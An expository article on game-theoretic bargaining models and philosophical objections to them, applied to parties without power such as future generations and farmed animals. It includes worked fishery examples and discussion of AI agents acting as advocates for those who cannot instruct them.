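# Bargaining power of parties that cannot walk away or retaliate

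## What a negotiation consists of, and three ways to have no power in it

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get favourable terms out of a negotiation. It comes mostly from what the party can fall back on if the talks fail, and from how much failure would hurt the other side. A shopper can try another shop, for example, and a trade union can call a strike. People who will be born a century from now have a large stake in what governments agree today about fisheries, forests and the climate, and farmed animals have a large stake in what farmers and retailers agree about cages. But neither group can leave the talks for something better, withhold anything the negotiators want, or retaliate afterwards. Economists have modelled bargaining mathematically since the middle of the twentieth century, and in their models such parties mostly get little or nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether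 rules of justice based on mutual benefit can cover them. The problem has recently become practical too, because some developers now build AI agents that speak for people or spend money on behalf of animals.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

Most of the modelling descends from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who could both benefit from collaborating in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. In one example, Bill and Jack can barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, together worth 12 to him. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, together worth 6 to him. What each party gets if there is no agreement is his *disagreement payoff*. Here each would keep what he has, so the disagreement payoffs are 12 and 6. The list of all the parties' disagreement payoffs, here (12, 6), is the *disagreement point*. Jack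 values the book more than Bill does, and Bill would much rather have the pen. If Bill trades everything except the box for everything Jack owns except the hat, Bill ends up with goods worth 24 to him, and Jack with goods worth 11 to him.

The *surplus* is what an agreement adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs. Strictly, Bill's gain of 12 in the barter cannot be added to Jack's gain of 5, because each man's numbers measure only his own preferences, in an arbitrary unit. The gains can be added if both sides measure them in money or something else they value alike. Money also allows a *transfer*, a payment from one party to another as part of the agreement.

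A negotiated agreement requires every party's consent. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating over the tariff it will charge on European goods. Either side can end the talks, which leaves the old tariff in place and the country outside the EU. Each negotiator can therefore refuse any deal worth less to it than no agreement (its disagreement payoff), but the right to refuse doesn't guarantee it anything more.

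Nash limited his theory to situations where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, and where some agreement could benefit both. These limits matter a good deal for weak parties, and many real conflicts meet neither condition.

The model also leaves out nearly everything a moral argument would mention. As Kıbrıs points out, two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point count as the same problem, however different they are in other respects. Who caused the trouble, or who has suffered longest, makes no difference unless it affects the payoffs. How much this matters depends on how the formula is used. Some theorists read a bargaining formula as a forecast of what negotiators will do, and others read it as advice to an arbitrator. A formula that gives some party nothing could be a sound forecast and still be poor advice.

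### No seat, a bad fallback, nothing to offer or withhold

People who call a party powerless may mean that it has no seat in the talks, that it does badly if the talks fail, or that the others neither need nor fear it. These conditions often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others.

A party has no seat when the others can reach an agreement without its consent. Animals are in this position almost everywhere. Stewart's *The Animal Gap in AI Governance* reports on a review of intergovernmental AI frameworks, which found that they systematically leave out animals' interests and that the few that mention animals mostly treat them as a resource or as part of an ecosystem.

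A party with no seat in a negotiation can still get better terms if the other side badly needs what it supplies. Adam Smith's *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), reports that many acts of parliament in Britain forbade workmen to combine to raise wages, while none forbade masters to combine to lower them. Workmen therefore had no lawful way to negotiate as a body, but where they were scarce, masters bid against one another and wages rose. Common labourers in New York earned the equivalent of two shillings sterling a day, and wages in North America were well above those in any part of England, although England was the richer country.

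The same chapter has the classic account of a poor disagreement payoff. Smith reckoned that a landlord or manufacturer could live for a year or two without employing anyone, while many workmen could not last a week without work. In the long run the master may need the workman as much as the workman needs him, "but the necessity is not so immediate".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a job yields 100 if employer and worker agree and nothing otherwise. If both end up with 0 when talks break down, the surplus is 100. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. When the parties can pay each other freely, it gives them equal money gains, so the wage is 50. Now suppose the worker has no savings and would end a dispute 40 in debt. The surplus grows to 140, because an agreement also spares the worker the debt. Each side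 gains 70, and the wage is −40 + 70 = 30. Having no savings cuts the wage substantially, from 50 to 30, but does not eliminate it.

Suppose instead that the employer already owns a machine that does the job equally well. The employer's disagreement payoff is now 100. Hiring the worker adds nothing to that, so an employer who cares only about money has no reason to offer any wage above zero. Even large savings would not help the worker get a higher wage. Unless the worker can harm the employer in some other way, the worker is now a *powerless party*, meaning one whose refusal does not make the others worse off and who cannot harm them. This is the only one of the three conditions that takes away the worker's whole share.

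Sociology arrived at a similar separation by another route. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, set the power of one actor over another equal to the other's dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The more one party wants what another controls, and the harder it is to get elsewhere, the more the first depends on the second. A worker without savings depends heavily on the employer, and this dependence is the employer's power over the worker. The worker's power is the employer's dependence on the worker, which can be high at the same time. It falls to zero only when the employer wants nothing the worker has, or can get it just as cheaply from someone else. Power in this sense belongs to a relation, not a person. People alive in 2150 have no power over people alive today, but they will have the same power over their own successors that people today have over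 them.

Farmed animals look at first like a poor example of a party that others can do without, since an egg farmer plainly needs hens. What the farmer does not need is the hens' consent. A hen cannot withhold eggs until it gets more space, so in the bargaining sense its refusal costs nothing. The farmer has reason to keep it healthy enough to lay, but this reason gives out at the point where better care costs more than it returns. Smith drew a comparable line between wages and keep. British labourers earned most in summer, when living was cheapest, because their pay followed the amount and value of the work. Someone wholly dependent on a master, such as a slave, would get a subsistence "proportioned to his daily necessities". (Enslaved people could at least flee or revolt, which gave their masters something to fear. Hens give farmers no such worry.)

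The gap is wider still with people not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that they neither cooperate nor exchange anything with the living, and that the imbalance of power is permanent, whereas among contemporaries it can shift. The living can run down a natural resource and leave their successors with fewer options, but remote future people cannot affect the well-being of anyone alive today. The entry notes a possible exception, since people who care about what happens after their death have interests that later generations could damage, for instance by letting a life's work fall into ruin. This gives future people little leverage, because they cannot tell the living what to do in return for having those interests protected. Nor can they offer payment. A government can borrow and leave them the bill, but it does not need their agreement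 and can do so whether or not it conserves anything for them.

These kinds of powerlessness have different remedies. Strike pay or unemployment benefit raises a poor disagreement payoff. A seat at the negotiation helps a party that the others need but have been able to ignore. Neither does much for a party that the others can do without. Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relation can move towards balance: the weaker side comes to want less, the weaker side finds another source for what it wants, the stronger side comes to value the weaker one more, or the stronger side loses its alternatives, typically because the weak form a coalition. A worker can save, learn a second trade and join a union, but an animal or an unborn person can do nothing comparable and has to rely on a change in what the powerful want or in what others allow the powerful to do.

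### What a spokesman changes

An *advocate* for a party of this kind is an AI agent that, unlike most AI representatives built so far, negotiates for someone who cannot instruct it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which each agent starts from a particular person's views and deliberates in their place. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts a delegate, who follows people's stated preferences, with a trustee, who acts in their best interests even where these differ from what they currently prefer. It notes that researchers have mostly judged AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their answers with people's survey answers. Because nobody can survey hens or the unborn, their advocate can only be a trustee, and there is no set of correct answers to check it against.

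The law of agency does not fit either. Under the definition that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes, a principal must show assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf, and the agent must act under the principal's control. An animal can neither show that assent nor control an agent. Loyalty is hard to verify even when the client is a human adult. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents that bargain for users, showed that an agent can reach an agreement without having represented its user faithfully. But a user can at least read the terms and object to them, which an animal cannot do.

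Even a loyal and skilled advocate has no seat until those who run the negotiation decide that an agreement requires its consent. Participants in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026), a study of AI as a mediator for other species, saw a related difficulty. Besides how well a system could represent a species, they considered what would make the representation legitimate and how people would interpret it once it entered a decision. Having an advocate also does not change what the client gets, or what the other parties lose, if the talks fail.

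A pilot project in Rwanda gave people a financial reason to help gorillas. Starting in 2024, the startup Tehanu linked digital wallets to the members of a mountain gorilla family in Volcanoes National Park, according to ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*. Facial recognition tells the gorillas apart, and an AI model spends the money in their wallets on work intended to benefit them, such as planting trees. Local people do the work and receive mobile payments when they finish, as Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer* reports. Brookings' *Interspecies money is here* argues that communities benefit economically from protecting the animals, and so lose more if the animals decline.

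This gives the gorillas a kind of leverage, since their neighbours now want something they can get only through the gorillas. But the money came from existing conservation funds. People chose to put it there, and the AI did not have to bargain for it. Brookings also presents the scheme as a way for animals to express simple preferences. That seems generous, since, according to ExplorersWeb, the AI decides what to buy and the animals take no part.

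### A fishery shared with the future

For example, the present users of a fishery might be deciding how hard to fish it. If they overfish, they earn 110 and leave nothing for future users. If they conserve the stock, they earn 90 and future users earn 30. All the figures are in the same unit, so they can be added.

The present users can also mix the two policies. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema and agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them the average value of the two outings. Similarly, if the fishery conserves with probability *q* and overfishes otherwise, the present users can expect 110 − 20*q* and the future users 30*q*. Alternating years of conservation and overfishing would give roughly the same payoffs, though a real fish stock may not respond so simply.

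| Policy | Present users | Future users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfish (*q* = 0) | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Even mix (*q* = ½) | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| Conserve (*q* = 1) | 90 | 30 | 120 |

"Future users" means whoever ends up depending on the fishery for a living. Present policy also affects which people will be born and how many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, but the example leaves out this complication.

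Without an agreement, the present users fish as they please, and overfishing gives them the highest payoff. The disagreement point is therefore (110, 0), and full conservation brings a surplus of 10. An advocate for the future users might obtain a seat in the negotiation, and even the right to veto any agreement. But a veto would not stop the fishing, so the boats would go out as before.

The fishery also violates both of Nash's restrictions. The present users can ruin the future users without their consent, and no mix of the two policies leaves both sides better off than they are at (110, 0). Conservation lowers the present users' payoff by 20 and raises the future users' payoff by 30, so both sides would be better off if the future users paid the present users between 20 and 30 to conserve. But the future users have no way to make that payment.

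## How bargaining formulas treat a party the others can do without

Conserving the fishery would bring its future users 30. Under the bargaining formula that Nash derived in 1950 and its two best-known rivals, the future users' share of that 30 depends mostly on what the present users can do without an agreement. The future users' own disagreement payoff of zero does not by itself determine their share.

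### Four conditions that lead to one formula

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, then proved that only one rule meets them all. The two people in his model are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's tastes. Their payoffs reflect how they feel about risk as well as what they like: an outcome worth 5 to someone is exactly as good, to that person, as an even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 10. The size of the unit and the position of the zero are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, the conditions are:

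- *No waste*, which economists call Pareto optimality. The parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- *Symmetry*. If the possible payoffs look the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- *Scale invariance*. Measuring one party's payoffs in a different unit, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If the parties would pick a certain agreement from a long list, they would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it.

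Symmetry expresses the assumption of equal bargaining skill. Nash defended the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, by imagining two people who already know which agreement they would reach. They should be willing to promise in advance not to consider some of the other possible agreements, since they would lose nothing by it.

The proof is short. Take the agreement at which the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs is largest, and choose each party's unit so that its gain there is 1. No possible agreement can now give gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, with gains of 1 + *a* and 1 + *b*, where *a* + *b* is positive. The parties could agree to a lottery that selects it with a small probability *ε* and otherwise selects the original agreement. The product of their expected gains would be

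(1 + *εa*)(1 + *εb*) = 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b*) + *ε*²*ab*.

For a small enough *ε*, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1, which contradicts 1 being the largest product available.

Now imagine a bigger, symmetrical set of options that contains all the real ones and in which gains can add up to 2 but no more. Symmetry requires equal gains, and the ban on waste requires that they add up to 2, so the parties choose (1, 1). The real options are a shorter list that still includes (1, 1), so they choose it there too. Changing back to the original units multiplies every product by the same constant, which leaves the same agreement on top. The only rule that meets all four conditions is therefore to choose the agreement that maximises

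(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂),

where *x* stands for a party's payoff under the agreement and *d* for its disagreement payoff.

In the barter between Bill and Jack, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept both the ball and the box, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. If he gave up both, he would gain 8 and Jack 6, and the product would be 48.

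A change in terms that helps one party and hurts the other raises the product of their gains only if the first party's gain grows by a larger factor than the second's shrinks. Taking much more from a party that already gains little is therefore hard to justify, because even a small loss is a large share of its gain. This gives a poor bargainer some protection, but only for its gains over the disagreement point.

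A formula that takes account of attitudes to risk gives a risk-averse party less. Kıbrıs shows this with the country that wants to join the European Union. Suppose the tariff *t* lies between 0 and 1, the country's payoff is *t*, the EU's is 1 − *t*, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The product of the payoffs, *t*(1 − *t*), is largest at *t* = ½. If the country is more averse to risk and its payoff is √*t*, the product is largest at *t* = ⅓. The country has the same alternatives as before, but settles for a lower tariff because it is less willing to gamble on getting a higher one.

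### Dividing the surplus when the parties can pay each other

Transfers simplify the problem. Suppose that *n* parties can earn a total of *V* by agreeing, and that their disagreement payoffs are *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. The surplus is

*S* = *V* − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

With transfers the parties can divide *S* in any way they like. The product of several numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each party gains the same amount:

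*x*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *S*/*n*.

The product formula assumes that each party gets its own disagreement payoff unless everybody agrees. Ray and Vohra (2024) extended it to negotiations in which some of the parties can make a deal without the rest.

The equal shares come from the symmetry condition. Without it, the remaining conditions allow a whole family of formulas, in which each party has a bargaining weight *p*ᵢ and the weights add up to 1. The parties then maximise the product of their gains after raising each gain to the power of its owner's weight. At the maximum, moving a little money from one party to another cannot increase the product, which requires the ratio of weight to gain to be the same for everyone. Gains are therefore proportional to weights:

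*x*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*S*.

A weight can be thought of as a head count. If three of the four parties in a negotiation pool their results, they receive ¾ of the surplus under the equal-shares formula, the same as a single party with a weight of ¾. Kalai (1977), in *Non-Symmetric Nash Solutions for Replications of 2-Person Bargaining*, used copies of a two-person problem in this way to study weighted solutions. In other uses, the weight stands for skill or anything else that makes one side bargain better than the other.

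### Solving the fishery

Suppose the present users may fish as they please unless they agree otherwise. The disagreement point is then (110, 0). Conserving with probability *q* changes the present users' payoff by −20*q* and the future users' payoff by +30*q*. The present users lose whenever *q* is above zero, so they refuse to conserve, and the solution is (110, 0).

Nash's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because its proof requires a possible agreement from which both sides gain. But the theorem is not needed here, since only one outcome leaves neither side worse off than it would be without an agreement.

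If the future users could pay, perhaps from a fund that someone had set up for them, the two sides would have a surplus to divide. Full conservation brings a total of 120, which is 10 more than the combined disagreement payoffs. Each side gains 5, so the present users end up with 115 and the future users with 5. The present users earn 90 by conserving, and the future users pay them 25 of the 30 that conservation is worth. Most of the benefit of conservation goes towards compensating the present users for not doing damage.

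The result is very different if fishing requires the future users' consent, given by someone with authority to speak for them. Suppose that the fishery stays closed for good without it, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). If neither side can pay the other, the parties maximise

(110 − 20*q*) × 30*q*.

This rises all the way from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1, where it equals 90 × 30 = 2,700, so they agree on full conservation, and the payoffs are (90, 30). With transfers the surplus is 120 and each side gets 60, which means that the present users pay the future users 30. (If the closure left the fish to the future users, so that they had 30 without any agreement, the surplus would be 90, and transfers would bring the present users 45 and the future users 75.)

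With both the right to consent and a fishery closed for good, the future users' disagreement payoff is still zero, as it was when the present users could fish freely. Yet they get 30 or 60 instead of 0 or 5, because the present users' disagreement payoff falls from 110 to 0. A party with nothing to fall back on can still do well if the others have nothing to fall back on either, as can a worker without savings whom an employer needs.

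The right to consent gives a party bargaining power only because the boats stay in harbour if that party refuses. Laws that change what happens when there is no agreement can therefore strengthen a party's bargaining position in ways that a veto alone cannot.

The future users lose their last 5 because they cannot pay, which is a different handicap from having no alternative. In most markets, someone who wants a thing more than its owner does can buy it.

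A larger bargaining weight does not make up for either handicap. Let *p* be the future users' weight. If the present users may fish freely and nobody can pay, the future users get nothing at any weight, because the surplus available to both sides is zero. If the future users can pay, they get 10*p*, which is 9 at a weight of 90% and cannot exceed 10. If fishing requires their consent and payments are possible, they get 120*p*.

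When consent is necessary but transfers are impossible, the weights matter little. The weighted formula then gives *q* = 5.5*p*, up to the maximum of 1, so the future users get full conservation with any weight of at least 2/11, or about 18%. Even with a weight of 10% they would get 16.5, which is more than even the best bargainer, with money to offer, could win for them if present users were free to fish without their consent.

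Even the payment case may overstate what the future users would get. Splitting the surplus equally assumes that a party with no power outside the talks bargains as effectively as one with a lot of outside power. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object that standard theory does not connect power outside the talks to power within them. In their example, two siblings are dividing an inheritance of ten euros. If they fight over it, the dispute wastes seven euros, and the sibling with the more influential lawyer gets two of the other three. The Nash solution gives each sibling half of the seven euros saved by agreeing, so the one with the more influential lawyer gets 5.5 and the other gets 4.5.

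Esteban and Sákovics argue that the weaker sibling should expect less. The siblings could get two euros and one euro by fighting, so they first agree on those amounts as minimums. That leaves seven euros to argue about, and a fight over them would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker one. They agree on new minimums to avoid that fight, and repeat this until nothing is left in dispute. The final shares are about 6.67 and 3.33 euros. When the parties are dividing a fixed sum and every fight would split the money in the same proportions, this procedure gives the same shares as setting the bargaining weights in the ratio of the disagreement payoffs.

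In the fishery, that ratio is 110 to 0. If the present users kept the same advantage in dividing the surplus of 10, they would take all of it, and the future users would get nothing even if they could pay. Whether real negotiations go this way is an empirical question. But the figure of 5 depends on treating the two sides as equals once the talks begin, and a party without power has little reason to expect equal treatment.

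### Two rival solutions with the same numbers

Many theorists have doubted the independence condition, since an option that nobody ends up choosing may still affect how much a party can hold out for. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a solution that, as Kıbrıs explains, replaces it with the condition that new options should never hurt a party as long as the best the other party could hope for stays the same.

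Their solution compares each party's gain with the largest gain it could get from any agreement the other side would accept. It chooses the agreement at which both parties achieve the same fraction of this maximum, and at which that fraction is as high as possible. When fishing requires consent and neither side can pay, the present users can hope for at most 110 and the future users for at most 30. Setting the fractions equal gives

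(110 − 20*q*)/110 = 30*q*/30,

so *q* = 11/13, or about 0.85. The present users get about 93 and the future users about 25, which is roughly 85% of the most that each could hope for.

The future users do slightly worse than under the Nash solution because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on the most the present users could get. If overfishing were physically impossible, that maximum would be 90, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would be full conservation. The possibility of overfishing thus leaves the future users nearly 5 worse off, even though they could veto it. The Nash solution is (90, 30) whether or not overfishing is possible.

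The *egalitarian solution*, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, gives all the parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. It requires a common unit, because the parties' gains can't be compared if each party's payoffs are on an arbitrary scale. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, doubling all of the EU's payoffs moves the egalitarian tariff from ½ to ⅔, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions keep it at ½. The fishery's payoffs are already in the same unit, so the parties' gains can be compared.

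If consent is necessary and transfers are impossible, the future users can gain at most 30. Equal gains then mean 30 each, although the present users could earn 90 by conserving, so they would have to throw away 60 that nobody else can use. The egalitarian solution allows this because it rules out waste only where avoiding it would benefit every party. One natural fix is to let the present users keep whatever does not reduce the future users' payoff, which gives (90, 30) again.

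| Rules of the fishery | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present users may fish freely, no transfers | (110, 0) | (110, 0) | (110, 0) |
| Present users may fish freely, transfers possible | (115, 5) | (115, 5) | (115, 5) |
| Consent necessary, no transfers | (90, 30) | about (93, 25) | (30, 30), or (90, 30) after the repair |
| Consent necessary, transfers possible | (60, 60) | (60, 60) | (60, 60) |

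These three solutions differ in how they divide a gain. When the present users may fish freely and nobody can pay, there is no shared gain to divide, and only the solutions' common requirement still applies, that no party end up with less than its disagreement payoff. Kıbrıs calls this *individual rationality* and builds it into the definition of each solution.

Kıbrıs also describes a *utilitarian* solution, which drops this requirement. It chooses the largest sum of payoffs and ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement. In the fishery it selects full conservation, because the payoffs then total 120 rather than 110, and the future users get 30 even though they can neither pay nor refuse. Kıbrıs notes that one can avoid leaving a party worse off by considering only agreements that nobody would reject. In the fishery, the result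 is then (110, 0) again.

A variant of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that Kıbrıs mentions also gives (110, 0). In this variant, a party's best hope may include agreements that the other side would refuse, so the future users could hope for 30 even when the present users may fish freely. But the variant still starts from 110 for the present users, which is the most they can get, and any gain for the future users would lower it.

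### Forecast, arbitration or fairness

Individual rationality is hard to dispute in a forecast, at least where the parties care only about their own payoffs. Economists often use the Nash solution as a forecast. Peitler, of the University of Vienna, notes that applied work commonly assumes bargaining will end in the Nash solution or a generalisation of it, in settings such as wage talks between firms and unions or price talks between hospitals and insurers. Kalai and Smorodinsky likewise say their axioms "describe the behavior of players".

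A forecast of (110, 0) is only as accurate as the payoffs it assumes, and present users may care about what happens to the fishery after them. The formula applies if they value each unit that goes to future users at less than two-thirds of a unit of their own. Above that, the 30 that future users gain would be worth more to them than the 20 they give up, and they would conserve without any bargaining.

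The terms an arbitrator can choose depend on whether the arbitrator can impose them. A mediator who can only suggest terms has to stay within what both sides would accept, for the same reason a forecaster does, but a court or legislature that can bind the present users doesn't. If it guarantees them 110, it is deciding what they are entitled to, and that decision needs a justification other than their power to refuse. Kıbrıs notes more generally that an axiom suited to one application may be wrong for another.

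Scholars disagree about what Nash intended. In his paper, he asks how much satisfaction each person "should expect to get", which sounds like a forecast, but he also calls the agreements that the two might reach "fair bargains". Kıbrıs reads him as describing what negotiators do. The economist Amartya Sen took the solution to be normative, a claim about what the parties ought to get, and criticised it on that basis. Sen accepted that a person with more to fear from a breakdown will probably settle for less, but thought it odd to call the result just.

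The philosopher Rawls (1999) objected in similar terms in *A Theory of Justice*. In his view, people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. A rule that gives each party a share in line with its "threat advantage", meaning how much better it can withstand a failure to agree, would bring these back, so he concluded that such a rule is not a conception of justice.

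He was criticizing an analysis that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite published in 1955. In it, two musicians, Matthew and Luke, disturb each other when they play at the same time and have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both of them play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather neither play. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

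Rawls changed the instruments so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Under the same method, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever and as often as he likes. Rawls thought something had clearly gone wrong, and he cited Sen as showing that Nash's solution has a similar ethical defect.

The drummer is in much the same position as the present users at (110, 0). Neither has to make a threat in the ordinary sense (Nash added deliberate threats to his theory in 1953). They do what suits them best, and the other side has nothing to offer that would change their minds. Rawls's diagnosis also applies to the fishery. He argues that the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point because it takes as given whatever would happen without an agreement. His remedy is to have people choose principles without knowing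 their place in society or even which generation they belong to, which removes the threat advantage before they choose.

Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* offers a serious defence of the Nash solution, though against a slightly different objection. Mariotti concedes that Nash's axioms are poor criteria of fairness, and quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought that people who read them that way had misunderstood Nash's motives. The independence condition, for instance, may be sensible for a rational individual, but there is no obvious reason why a fair arbitrator should follow it. Mariotti still argues that the solution itself is fair, and supports this with a separate proof that does not use that condition.

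The proof relies on a weak test of impartiality that Patrick Suppes and Sen developed. An agreement fails the test if some other possible agreement would give both parties more, either as it stands or after the parties swap places. Few people would defend an agreement that fails, since an impartial judge should not care which party is in which place. But an arbitrator usually cannot compare a unit of one party's payoff with a unit of the other's. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only one that does not depend on the choice of units and passes the test whatever the true comparison is.

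For example, suppose that future users in the fishery with consent and no transfers are much poorer than present users, and that each unit is worth 3.3 times as much to them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs, about 93.1 and 25.4 in the original units, become 93.1 and 83.8 in comparable ones. The payoffs from full conservation become 90 and 99. If the parties swapped places, these would be 99 and 90, and both would exceed the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore fails the test, and the Nash solution passes.

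That is a good reason for an impartial arbitrator to prefer the Nash solution for dividing gains. It helps the future users less when the present users may fish freely, because Mariotti applies the test to payoffs net of the disagreement payoffs. Measured from (110, 0), conservation gives the present users a loss of 20 and the future users a gain of 30. Swapping the two sides still leaves one of them with a loss, so comparing (110, 0) with conservation does not show it to be unfair. Without the subtraction, conservation has a larger total payoff, 120 against 110, and gives the worse-off side more, 30 against 0. An arbitrator who subtracts the 110 first has already accepted the present users' claim to it, which is what Rawls disputed.

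## When threats to leave, delay or harm count

The formulas above take the disagreement point as fixed and omit how long the talks last. Negotiators try to influence both. They stall, threaten to go elsewhere, and sometimes threaten to leave the other side worse off than if the talks had never begun. Economists call a threat *credible* if the party making it would have reason to carry it out once the other side defied it. A union with a full strike fund can credibly threaten a long strike, but a shopper can't credibly threaten to go hungry unless the baker cuts the price of bread.

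### The cost of waiting

The standard model of delay comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next proposal a round later. The players can continue indefinitely, but delay makes any share worth less to them. In the most widely used version, each player has a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1, and a share that arrives one round later is worth *δ* times as much.

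Let *x* be the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and *y* the share that the second player keeps when proposing. Neither will offer the other more than it takes to make waiting pointless, so

1 − *x* = *δ*₂*y* and 1 − *y* = *δ*₁*x*,

which gives

*x* = (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂).

If the first player's discount factor is 0.99 and the second's is 0.90, the first keeps 0.10/0.109, or about 92% of the pie. The second, more impatient player keeps only about 9% even when proposing first. The players agree in the first round because both can work out what would happen later. A vow by the impatient player to reject anything below half would not be credible, since accepting 8% now is as good for that player as waiting to propose.

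Impatience is one possible source of the bargaining weights in the weighted Nash formula. As the rounds get shorter, the first player's share approaches *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), or about 91% in the example, where each *r* is the rate at which a player discounts the future. In another version of the model, each player loses a fixed amount for every round. Rubinstein proved that a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player then takes the whole pie, however small the difference.

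In the fishery, the present users keep earning 110 while the talks continue. If the future users have a fund to pay from, there is a surplus of 10 to divide. If the present users propose first, and the discount factors are 0.99 for them and 0.90 for the future users, the future users get about 0.8 instead of the 5 they would get from an equal split. Without a fund there is no surplus, and the talks can continue indefinitely at no cost to the present users.

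How the parties treat each other during the talks can matter too. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the payoffs in each round without an agreement depend on how both players act in that round. They found that the model can then have several equilibria, whereas Rubinstein's formula gives a single answer.

Patience is harder to define when an advocate does the bargaining, because the delay harms those it represents rather than the advocate. An AI agent can negotiate for a year with almost no harm to itself, but a year is a large part of a caged hen's life. Suppose a retailer wants an agreement on cages, perhaps because it needs a welfare label. Its discount factor is 0.99, while the harm of delay to the hens corresponds to a factor of 0.90. If the advocate proposes first and bargains using the hens' discount factor, it gets about 9% of the gains from the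 agreement. If the retailer believes the advocate is as patient as itself, the advocate gets about 50%.

In the model this show of patience has no downside, since the parties agree at once. A real retailer might stall to find out whether the advocate means it, and the hens would suffer in the meantime. At the hens' own discount factor, 50% later is better than 9% now only if it comes within 16 rounds. Even this calculation treats the hens as a single client, when those that live through the delay may be dead before the new cages arrive, so that one group suffers for the benefit of another. The model does not settle whether an advocate may make that choice for them.

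### Leaving for good

A party's *outside option* is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good. For a worker on strike, the outside option is a job with another employer, while the disagreement payoff is strike pay. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that an outside option makes no difference unless a bargainer would actually take it. They called it naive to use the outside option in place of the disagreement payoff in the Nash formula.

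Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing 100, and both get nothing while they disagree. Without outside options, each gets 50. If one party could get 30 elsewhere, the other can ignore any threat to leave, because nobody gives up 50 for 30. If that party could get 60 elsewhere, the threat is credible, and the other has to offer 60 but has no reason to offer more. By contrast, people who "split the difference" first give that party the value of its outside option, then divide the rest equally.

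| Outside option | Share if only credible exits count | Share if the parties split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

Binmore and his colleagues tested the two predictions in a laboratory, and the one based on credible exits did well. In Ray and Vohra's extension of Nash's formula, however, a person's outside option can count in either way, depending on whether it is also what that person gets when no agreement exists.

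The distinction can help a weak party when the strong party might leave. Suppose a rule keeps the boats in harbour during the talks, and the present users can fish freely only by abandoning the talks for good. Their 110 is now an outside option. An equal split of the 120 from conservation would give them only 60, so they would leave unless they got 110. They therefore get 110 and the future users get 10, twice as much as when the boats keep fishing during the talks. But the future users still need a fund, because if they cannot pay, no form of conservation gives the present users 110, and the present users leave.

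An outside option would do less for powerless parties than it does for workers, and future people have none. A hen with a place at a sanctuary would be better off, but a farmer who can buy another hen would not improve the cage to keep the first one.

### Threats to make things worse

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his 1950 theory to situations where people can make threats. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) explain in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail. These declarations determine the disagreement point, and the parties then share the gains from avoiding it. A party therefore picks its threat for its effect on the final division, even if it would hate to carry it out.

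With transfers the result is simple. Let *s* be the largest total the two can achieve, and let *d* be the lead over the other party that the first can secure when each tries only to do better relative to the other. The payoffs are

½*s* + ½*d* and ½*s* − ½*d*.

A threat therefore helps the party making it if it hurts the other side more, and each unit added to the gap raises that party's payoff by half a unit. A player who cannot act is at risk only when another player can harm them while losing less. For example, if one player chooses between payoffs of (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the other has no choice to make, both get 1 under this solution, because the active player cannot hurt the passive one without losing just as much.

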